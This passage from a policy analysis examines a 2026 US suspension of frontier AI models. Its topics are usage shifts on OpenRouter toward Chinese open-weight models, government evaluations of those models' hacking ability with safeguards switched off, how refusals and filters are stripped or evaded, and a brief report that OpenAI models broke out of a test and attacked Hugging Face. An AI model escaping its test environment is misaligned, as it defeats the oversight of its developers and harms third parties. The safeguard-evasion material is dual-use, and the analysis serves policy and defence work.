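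The suspension therefore probably moved one or two percentage points of OpenRouter's traffic away from Anthropic, and at most about three. How much of that traffic went to Chinese models is unknown.

### A trend that began earlier

Critics of the order often cite a much bigger number, the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter from under 2 per cent of traffic to 61 per cent. Both ends of it are real, but the dates matter:

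| Period | Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest week in late 2024 | 1.2% | Open-weight |
| November 2024 to November 2025, average | 13% | Open-weight |
| Highest weeks of 2025 | nearly 30% | Open-weight |
| February 2026 | 61% | All Chinese |
| August 2026 | more than 60% | All Chinese |

The 2025 figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The February figure comes from *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026), published nearly four months before the order, and the August figure comes from Fortune (2026). Most of the rise happened in the winter of 2025–26. Two months after the June suspension, the share was about the same as in February, so the suspension had no visible effect on the total.

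American companies are a possible exception. Quartz (2026) cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 4.5 per cent of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026, their share was above 30 per cent every week and peaked at 46 per cent. The figures for July are higher. Fortune (2026) gives 57 per cent for one week that month, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites estimates of about 60 per cent from Bloomberg and 63 per cent from GuruFocus. The sources don't all count in the same way, since Fortune called 58 per cent a record in mid-July, although GuruFocus had reported 63 per cent for an earlier week.

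Even so, American companies' use of Chinese models rose by ten points or more around the time of the suspension or just after it. Fear of another shutdown could be part of the reason, but GLM-5.2 came out in the same weeks, and AI bills rose too. DigitalToday reports that several American AI companies had switched from flat-rate subscriptions to charging by the token. Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta began capping staff use or steering people towards cheaper models. Pressure to cut spending would have given companies a reason to try Chinese models even if Washington had not suspended an American one.

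In July a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak link between price and use across the models on OpenRouter, where a 10 per cent lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. At that rate, a model that cost a tenth as much as another would get roughly 12 to 16 per cent more use, far too little to explain a rise from 1 to 61 per cent.

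That estimate probably understates the effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better and users pay for the quality. Price should matter much more once a cheap model can do the same job. The most likely explanation for the trend is that the Chinese models had been cheap all along and by early 2026 had become good enough for a large share of routine coding. The suspension changed neither their prices nor their quality.

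Token counts also exaggerate how much work has moved. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 needed about 16,000. A company that moved such a task from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would raise the Chinese token count 2.6 times as much as it lowered the American one. The extra tokens would also shrink GLM-5.2's price advantage by the same factor.

### Tokens, requests and money

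OpenRouter says its rankings don't measure users or spending. They leave out requests that users keep private, companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a big cloud provider, and the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbot apps. More than half of the platform's use comes from outside the United States, though over 80 per cent of its tokens are in English. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* says OpenRouter's users are disproportionately independent developers. In 2025, more than half of the open-weight models' tokens on the platform were used for role-play and storytelling.

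Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter looks smaller when counted in requests rather than tokens. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, the five Chinese developers named in OpenRouter's chart had 46 per cent of requests, including 26.5 per cent for DeepSeek, while Anthropic had 5.5 per cent. Over roughly the same month, Chinese models had about 72 per cent of the tokens processed by the ten busiest models. Several of the busiest models were also free to use, so heavy use of them does not necessarily reflect a strong preference.

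In August, according to Fortune, Anthropic had about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else's. Epoch AI found a wider gap in revenue outside OpenRouter, where six leading Chinese companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Revenue, by contrast, understates the use of Chinese models, since a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own machines pays Z.ai nothing. Many American users reach Chinese models through hosting companies such as Featherless, which keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). The Chinese developers may earn little from these users.

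Revenue is therefore the better guide to whether access restrictions delay rival labs, because those labs need money to train their next models. Token counts are a somewhat better guide to how much work runs on models without an American developer's safeguards. If a restriction sent thousands of programmers to a free model, considerably more work would run without those safeguards, even though Z.ai's finances would hardly change.

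The gap between tokens and money also shows that less demanding work moves first. The delivery company DoorDash gives what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi. Airbnb told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited" and only through American hosts. Fable 5 was at the other end of the market, where users pay $50 for a million tokens because cheaper models fail at the task. Users who lose such a model will probably try the next-best expensive one, which in June was Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A rule that took away all the leading American models at once would leave them with a much harder choice, and the June episode offers little evidence of what they would do.

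Aubakirova and colleagues offer one reason a short cut-off might still have lasting effects. Most users on OpenRouter stop using a model within months, but some groups stay. About 40 per cent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in the month it came out were still using it five months later, well above the rate for people who started later. The researchers think no earlier model had solved these users' problems, and that they then built their systems around the one that did. If so, a developer wins its most loyal customers in the weeks just after a launch, and Fable 5 was switched off for most of those weeks. But a rival could take those customers only if it solved the same problems, and in June no model on general sale was as strong as Fable 5.

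### What users did after earlier cut-offs

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free tokens to developers who moved to their models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to some corporate customers in China through its cloud service, but the block still gave Chinese labs customers at home, much as the chip ban did for Huawei. It did little for them abroad. In some weeks the following winter, their open-weight models accounted for barely more than 1 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Those models began to spread only after DeepSeek released V3 and R1, which were good enough to compete.

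After Anthropic banned majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, users could easily get around the ban through foreign subsidiaries and resellers, so fewer of them needed a substitute. The June order took the model away from everyone, which led to fewer workarounds and more switching to other models.

In a third kind of cut-off, customers apply a developer's rules to themselves. According to *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026), Goldman Sachs stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in April 2026 and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June, after a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. Lo expects most foreigners who lose the best American models to settle for "good enough" Chinese ones. The banks are well placed to test this because they have staff doing similar work in Hong Kong and in cities where Anthropic sells Claude. They could see which tools the Hong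 Kong staff adopted and whether their work suffered.

### Governments and corporate buyers

Foreign governments reacted to the order immediately, at least in their statements. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Within days of the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser count both as responses to Washington. Like GLM-5.2, these models must have been in development for some time, so the order can explain the advertising and perhaps the release dates, but not the decision to build them.

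New funding or purchasing rules would be a better sign of a change in policy, but they take longer. GPS is a useful precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The allies faced more than a possibility in June 2026, when they lost a service without warning.

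The precedent has limits, because a satellite network is expensive but finished once it works, whereas a country that trained its own frontier model would have to train another within months to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could do this. They suggest that the others negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and run open-weight models on their own computers as a fallback. The fallback model will often be Chinese.

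Companies had cheaper ways to protect themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to find every piece of software that calls a frontier model, directly or through a supplier, and to be ready to switch it to another model. Some programs move to a developer's newest model automatically, so a company could have been relying on Fable 5 without choosing it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended that buyers check for export-control risk before signing a contract. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

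The risk looked less like a quarrel between Anthropic and the White House after the government also asked OpenAI to limit access to its next release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I don't like the government picking winners and losers for access to AI." CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly statements and advice. A company that sets up a second model as a reserve may keep sending nearly all its work to the first, so its usage figures would hardly change until the next shutdown, when it could switch within hours.

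### Whether the substitutes will last

All these plans assume that somebody will keep publishing models good enough to fall back on. Events in the summer of 2026 supported that assumption. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at once, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It charges $15 for a million tokens of output, which is expensive for a Chinese model but less than a third of Fable 5's price. By late October OpenRouter listed a Kimi K3.1 Pro and newer models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent. A user shut out of an American model that autumn had more alternatives than in June, and K3 was much closer to the frontier than anything a Chinese lab had offered before.

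Users can count on the prices of Chinese models less than on access to the models themselves. Chinese AI companies accept thin margins, according to Fortune, and now face the November rule on rented chips. A hosted service can raise prices or limit usage when computing power runs short, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them if they pay for the hardware.

Beijing's export policy is a bigger uncertainty. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.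 The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

The draft appears milder than the American order of June. It does not restrict hosted access, as that order did, or try to recall weights that are already public. It matters because a Chinese lab with a restricted technology might need permission, even if the process is simple, before publishing its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think Beijing could tighten the rules if, for example, attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Beijing has already kept Nvidia's H200s waiting in Hong Kong even though this hurt its own AI companies, so it might also accept losing some influence abroad.

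If Beijing did stop new open releases, the damage to foreign users would build up slowly. They would keep K3, but a fallback that is four to eight months behind the frontier today would be 16 to 20 months behind a year later. Open-weight models from other countries could fill part of the gap. They accounted for 13.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to November 2025, against 13.0 per cent for Chinese ones, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the platform's ten most-used models in October 2026. How well they could replace the Chinese models depends on whether American companies keep publishing weights while their own government is restricting access to their strongest models.

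## What safeguards the substitutes carry

Users who switch from a gated American model to an open-weight one leave the gated model's safeguards behind. This hardly matters for routine programming, but it does matter for the few people who would use a model to break into computers. Hacking is also the area with the best evidence about the substitutes.

### What survives when the weights are public

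A developer that hosts its own model receives every request, so it can filter and monitor requests and ban users. It can also fix weaknesses after people find them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that all these measures depend on controlling access. Once the weights are public, nobody can apply these safeguards to every copy.

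What remains is whatever the developer built into the weights, usually trained refusals. A capable user can remove these from a downloaded model.

| Safeguard | Closed model, hosted by its developer | Open-weight model, hosted by any company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the host alters the model | Until the user removes them |
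| Filters on questions and answers | Yes | If the host adds them | No |
| Account checks, monitoring and bans | Yes | If the host bothers | No |
| Later repairs | Yes | If the host installs them | If the user wants them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Yes | One host can stop, others carry on | No |

Resold access to a closed model keeps some of these protections. The developer's filters still check each request, but one account may serve hundreds of strangers, so the developer can't tell which of them is dangerous.

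A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the weights. The model then has no refusal to remove, and a user would have to teach it the skill, which takes expertise, data and computing power. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's launch post as unusually frank about how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack.

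### The joint test of Kimi K3

No one has reported such a reduction in K3. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to use it to achieve increasingly serious results. The first is crashing the program, one near the top of the scale is controlling the order in which the program runs its instructions, and the last is full code execution, which lets the attacker run anything on the target.

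The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench and the figures for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
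| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 often started an attack on the browser but never finished one in 41 attempts. This doesn't prove that it can't, because a model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would still fail all 41 attempts about one time in twenty. But the gap between K3 and the American models is far too large to be luck.

The network test is easier than attacking a real network. It has no defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers planted a route for the model to find. K3's one complete success in ten attempts therefore means it can attack a small, badly defended network if somebody has already given it a way in.

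K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot released the weights four days after the results came out, so the testers presumably used a hosted copy. Filters and monitoring were possible on that copy. Some of the missing protection was therefore Moonshot's choice and would have been missing even if it had kept the weights private.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but the versions on public sale have them on. The table therefore compares the publicly available K3 with versions of the American models that almost nobody can use. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the American models than the 76 per cent figure suggests, though nobody has published how much less.

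The Decoder suggests why K3 codes so well but is comparatively weak at hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, those answers would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. That fits Zhipu's failed attempt to collect cybersecurity material from Fable. It would also mean that good safeguards on a hosted model limit what other models can learn from its answers. But Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have been much use for distillation.

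### How long the substitutes take to catch up at hacking

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for more than ten years' experience. It then compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model that had done about as well.

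| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

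The fourth row comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI trusts its network results less than its short-task results, because it has fewer networks and because a model may stall on them from poor long-range planning rather than poor hacking. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

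In July AISI would not predict whether open-weight models could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models matched it in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences than the earlier network. Moonshot launched the model in October and released its weights in November.

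The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and one other model on 12 June. About five months later, anyone could download a model that did as well as Mythos 5 on these networks. It may not match Mythos 5 at every kind of hacking, and by December Mythos 5 was no longer at the frontier. Neither Mythos 5 nor the downloadable model completed AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that those two OpenAI models completed it in every run they finished, again with their safeguards off.

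*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the tests and that a successful run cost about $42. These results are discouraging for Moonshot's attempt to reduce the model's hacking skills. One possible explanation is that writing a new browser exploit and working through a company network are different abilities. The network attack depends on planning, patience and general competence with computers, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot may have reduced the first ability and left the second almost unchanged.

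### What attackers were using in late 2026

A report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called it "almost certain" that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. For a while criminals held back. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) attributes this to restricted access, high cost and little incentive to change methods that already worked, and says all three were weakening by July. Even so, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) said on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace at which software makers were issuing patches.

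Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that its officials blamed automated attack software, originally written to test defences, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model, so these resellers are in the same business as those in Beijing's university district.

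The attackers exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents the NCSC had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency believes the AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new capability.

Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described a similar pattern at a conference in November. His company follows dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents, and many of them use older open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards he called easy to overcome. In one case an attacker gave an agent very simple instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in the systems of a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

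Restricting access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is irrelevant to these attackers, because they don't need a frontier model. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly considers open-weight models extremely useful for organising many kinds of attack. There is little sign that the restrictions drove attackers to open models, which were already cheap and free of monitoring. The rise that the NCSC saw began in September, two months after the government had lifted the June order. The agency also gave no breakdown between open models and resold ones, which matters because a developer can act against a reseller's account but can do nothing about a downloaded model.

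Developers' own reports can't supply the missing breakdown. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being observed. Developers have records of misuse of their hosted models, but misuse of an open-weight model comes to light only if the victim investigates and finds traces of it. Comparing reported cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are.

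### Two users turned away from the same model

Suppose two people lose access to a gated model on the same day. One goes back to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and the other moves to GLM-5.2. AISI has compared these two models directly:

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | About equal | About equal |
| Simulated company network | Gets further | Keeps pace to step 11, then stalls |
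| Cost per task that both solve reliably | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Who could notice misuse | Anthropic | The host, or nobody |
| Who reads the user's data | Anthropic | The host, or nobody |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes | No |

GLM-5.2 serves legitimate users fairly well, at less than half the cost. It may even be the better choice for defending a network. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion. According to Just Security, the model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM-5.2, running on its own machines.

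For harmful work, a rough measure of how much a model helps is:

help = the model's ability × the share of harmful requests that get through

Take ExploitBench scores as the measure of ability. The gated model has 76 and GLM-5.2 has 24. Opus 4.6 gets 24 as well, on the assumption that it is about as good as GLM-5.2 here too. Assume that GLM-5.2 lets every request through, as it largely did in AISI's tests. Much then depends on how good the closed models' safeguards are, and the figures for that are assumptions:

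| Harmful requests that hosted safeguards stop | Help from the gated model | Help from Opus 4.6 | Help from GLM-5.2 | Gating lowers risk if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 12 | 24 | Always |
| 90% | 7.6 | 2.4 | 24 | Fewer than 24% of users move to GLM-5.2 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 24 | Fewer than 2% move |

In the middle row, a user who settles for Opus 4.6 gets a third as much help as the gated model gave, and a user who moves to GLM-5.2 gets three times as much. Replacing GLM-5.2 with K3, which scores 32, lowers the middle threshold from 24 to about 18 per cent. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by only a percentage point or two in June 2026, so most users probably stayed with closed models, but nobody knows the exact split.

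Restricting access to a model helps most when the model's own safeguards are weak, and can do harm when they are strong. The 12 June order covered both the weakly safeguarded Mythos 5 and the strongly safeguarded Fable 5. Withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone could well have increased the total help available to would-be attackers, unless the bypass that worried officials was much broader than the one Amazon found.

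The multiplication is crude, partly because some attacks need a skill that the weaker model lacks completely. Neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 reached full code execution on any task, so restricting access to the stronger model lowers the risk of harm that requires it, no matter how many users switch. This holds only until an open-weight model gains the skill.

The calculation also describes people who change models for ordinary reasons, such as an employee who switches for work and months later has a grudge. It doesn't cover an attacker who picks whichever model helps him most. If that is GLM-5.2 rather than the safeguarded American model, he can use it with or without a gate, and a gate that only removes one of his options can't make him better off.

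Gating can still make such an attacker harder to catch. The Chinese espionage group used Anthropic's service in 2025 even though open-weight models were already available. If gating had pushed the group to run one of those models on its own machines, it would have lost some capability but avoided the developer's monitoring. Which effect matters more depends on whether the developer would have detected the group and acted on what it found.

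AISI regards the four to seven months as preparation time, when people protecting networks can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Giving only defenders access makes good use of those months. The June order did this poorly, because it also cut off the partners to whom Anthropic had given Mythos 5 for defensive work.

### What limits casual use

Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up only half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 18 of them to hold the weights alone. The file is also more than forty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Keeping most of the weights in slower memory costs less but makes the model slower, and few people will run K3 at home either way.

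Cost will not stop many criminals from using the model. Just Security points out that anyone can run it on computers leased from a cloud provider. At $2 an hour for each H100, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate its training cost, 18 of them cost $36 an hour. Buying answers from a company that hosts the model for many customers at once costs even less. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

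Because K3 is so large, a casual user is likely to be a hosting company's customer, and that company could monitor use, add filters and close accounts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For models as large as K3, hosts and the owners of rented chips seem the natural chokepoints. But there are many of them, in many countries, and a customer whom one host turns away can try another.

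Smaller models would remove even the check that hardware provides. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* predicts that the guardrails on hosted models will fail in the long term, because cheap open models can run on people's own computers, and several working together can do more than one. In the tests so far, the open-weight models closest to the frontier have been very large. How long hardware remains an obstacle depends on how quickly their abilities reach models small enough to run on a personal computer.

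## Estimating the effect of gating on diffusion

Gating can slow a rival lab by denying it model outputs to distill and help with research. It can also speed the lab up by sending it customers and giving its government a reason to spend more. A short formula compares these effects, but its inputs are uncertain.

### The break-even point

Let λ be the rival's acquisition rate, the chance per month that it obtains a model as good as the gated one. The expected wait is 1 ÷ λ months. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, so λ is about 1/7, or 14 per cent a month.

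A lab can get there by several routes. CNAS (2026) lists extra computing power (smuggled, rented or home-made), industrial espionage and distillation, and a lab also has its own research. If the routes are independent, their rates add up to λ. Gating blocks only the routes that use the gated model, so the estimate needs three more numbers:

- s is the share of λ that comes from access to the gated model.
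- e is the share of that access that gating removes.
- r is the extra effort that gating provokes, as a proportional rise in λ.

Gating takes away s × e of the rate and adds r:

new rate = λ × (1 − s × e + r)

expected wait in months = 7 ÷ (1 − s × e + r)

Gating therefore slows the rival only if s × e is larger than r. Suppose that 30 per cent of a lab's rate comes from access (s = 0.3) and gating removes half of that access (e = 0.5), so that s × e is 0.15:

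| Extra effort, r | 1 − s × e + r | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 7.8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 7.0 months |
| 0.30 | 1.15 | 6.1 months |

With little extra effort, the lab arrives about three weeks later than it would have without the gate, and with a lot, it arrives four weeks earlier. All these inputs are illustrative.

### Evidence on the three inputs

The gap that computing power can't explain suggested that access supplies between 5 and 30 per cent of Chinese labs' progress, or 45 per cent if distillation accounts for the whole gap. A second estimate of this share starts from Epoch AI's guess that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. By the earlier lag formula, a threefold saving shortens the lag by six to nine months, which would put s at about a half. But that formula predicts lags about twice as long as the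 measured ones, and halving the six to nine months lowers s to between 0.3 and 0.4.

Even that is probably too high for most labs, because Epoch AI's evidence comes largely from small models that imitate larger ones and lose much of their ability. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in one mathematics contest. Of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, one with nearly as many active weights as R1 solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion weights solved 28.9 per cent.

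Labs can also replace a teacher model with human experts or reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* points out that American developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for worked solutions by human experts, and that China has plenty of experts too. Chinese labs use models because models are cheaper. DeepSeek also trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from a teacher's answers, which was less efficient but worked. A middle value of 0.15 for s seems reasonable.

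The share probably differs between labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology companies can get data from users of the parent company's other products. If so, gating would hurt Moonshot and Zhipu more than Alibaba. But Anthropic later attributed the largest distillation campaign against Claude to Alibaba, so a large company with its own data still wanted data from Claude.

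Evidence on e is mixed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. The labs also need little material. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A lab with 100 billion tokens could lose 90 per cent of them and still have more than twice the 4 billion used for R1. The share of accounts that a developer closes therefore overstates e.

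On the other hand, defences do seem to slow the labs somewhat. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and the Business Times cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. If the safeguards added between two weeks and a month to a six-month project, s × e would be 0.08 to 0.14. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and the model's size could explain the delay by itself, since GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the model behind its stopgap, GLM-5.4.

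Gating a single model seems to do little to limit diffusion. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on three simulated networks within about five months. That is at the short end of the usual lag for open-weight models in hacking. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could still learn from Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model, and from every other model on sale. Plausible values of e range from 0.1 for a gate around one model to 0.8 for strict checks by every leading American developer.

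The evidence on r is the weakest. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. If the controls caused the narrowing, r was larger than s × e for chips. But cheaper methods, open publication and distillation could all have narrowed the gap without extra effort by China, and nobody knows how small the gap would be if China had been free to buy chips.

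Labs also need money, people and computing power to turn extra effort into better models. By the lag formula, a lab that gets 10 per cent more computing power reaches each level about 0.5 to 0.8 months sooner, equivalent to an r of 0.08 to 0.13. Chinese labs can't easily turn new revenue into computing power because they are short of chips as well as money. The chip controls therefore hold r down, and loosening them while gating models would make the gate more likely to backfire. A range of 0 to 0.15 for r, with a middle value of 0.05, allows for some response without assuming that Chinese labs were idle before.

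With all three inputs at their middle values, the expected wait is 7.1 months, two days longer than with no gate. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Wait at low value | Wait at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, share owed to access | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 6.8 months | 8.0 months |
| e, share of access removed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.8 months | 7.5 months |
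| r, extra effort | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7.4 months | 6.4 months |

Moving s, the share owed to access, from its low to its high value changes the wait by 1.2 months, more than for either of the other inputs. But extra effort, r, has a larger effect per percentage point. When gating removes 40 per cent of access, one point of r cancels two and a half points of s. The wait ranges from 6.1 months, with every input at the value least favourable to gating, to 10.9 months, with every input at the most favourable. Ahmed's forecast of up to nine months falls inside that range, but it includes the effect of the new chip rule.

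The balance also depends on how long each effect lasts. A lab can lose and regain access immediately, whereas a new customer or state grant can help it for years. The June order lasted 18 days. At an s × e of 0.15, it would have set a rival lab back by less than three days of progress, which the lab could have made up with under 1 per cent more effort for a year.

### Who finds a substitute first

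A restriction also delays people who would use the model to protect networks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares their delay with that of "sophisticated adversaries", such as state agencies and organised criminal groups. The defenders in the paper are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many short of money and staff.

In Commey's model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate equal to the sum of the rates for each route. For example, an adversary that could get one by distillation at a rate of 0.40 a year, by theft at 0.30 and from a foreign release at 0.25 would have a total rate of 0.95 a year and an expected wait of about 1.05 years. Commey assumes this total rate for adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, whose expected wait is about 1.43 years.

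He then adds up how long each group has a substitute, giving later years less weight through a discount rate of 35 per cent a year. A restriction leaves adversaries with the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders with 1.90, while publishing the weights immediately would give each group 2.86. At any positive discount rate, a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

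Commey's second result concerns who gains from release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the share of access removed. Release is worth something only to people who would otherwise have nothing, so this chance, multiplied by the capability's usefulness, is what release adds. With equal usefulness for everyone, the figures after one year are:

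| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute | Share of the capability's value that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Low-skill attackers | about 0 | about 0 | about 1.00 |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it may help low-skill attackers most, since they have almost no way around a restriction. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should publish their weights. That depends on how much harm each group does with the capability and how much protection defenders get from it. The order of these gains can also change. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, adversaries would gain 0.82 from release and defenders 0.22.

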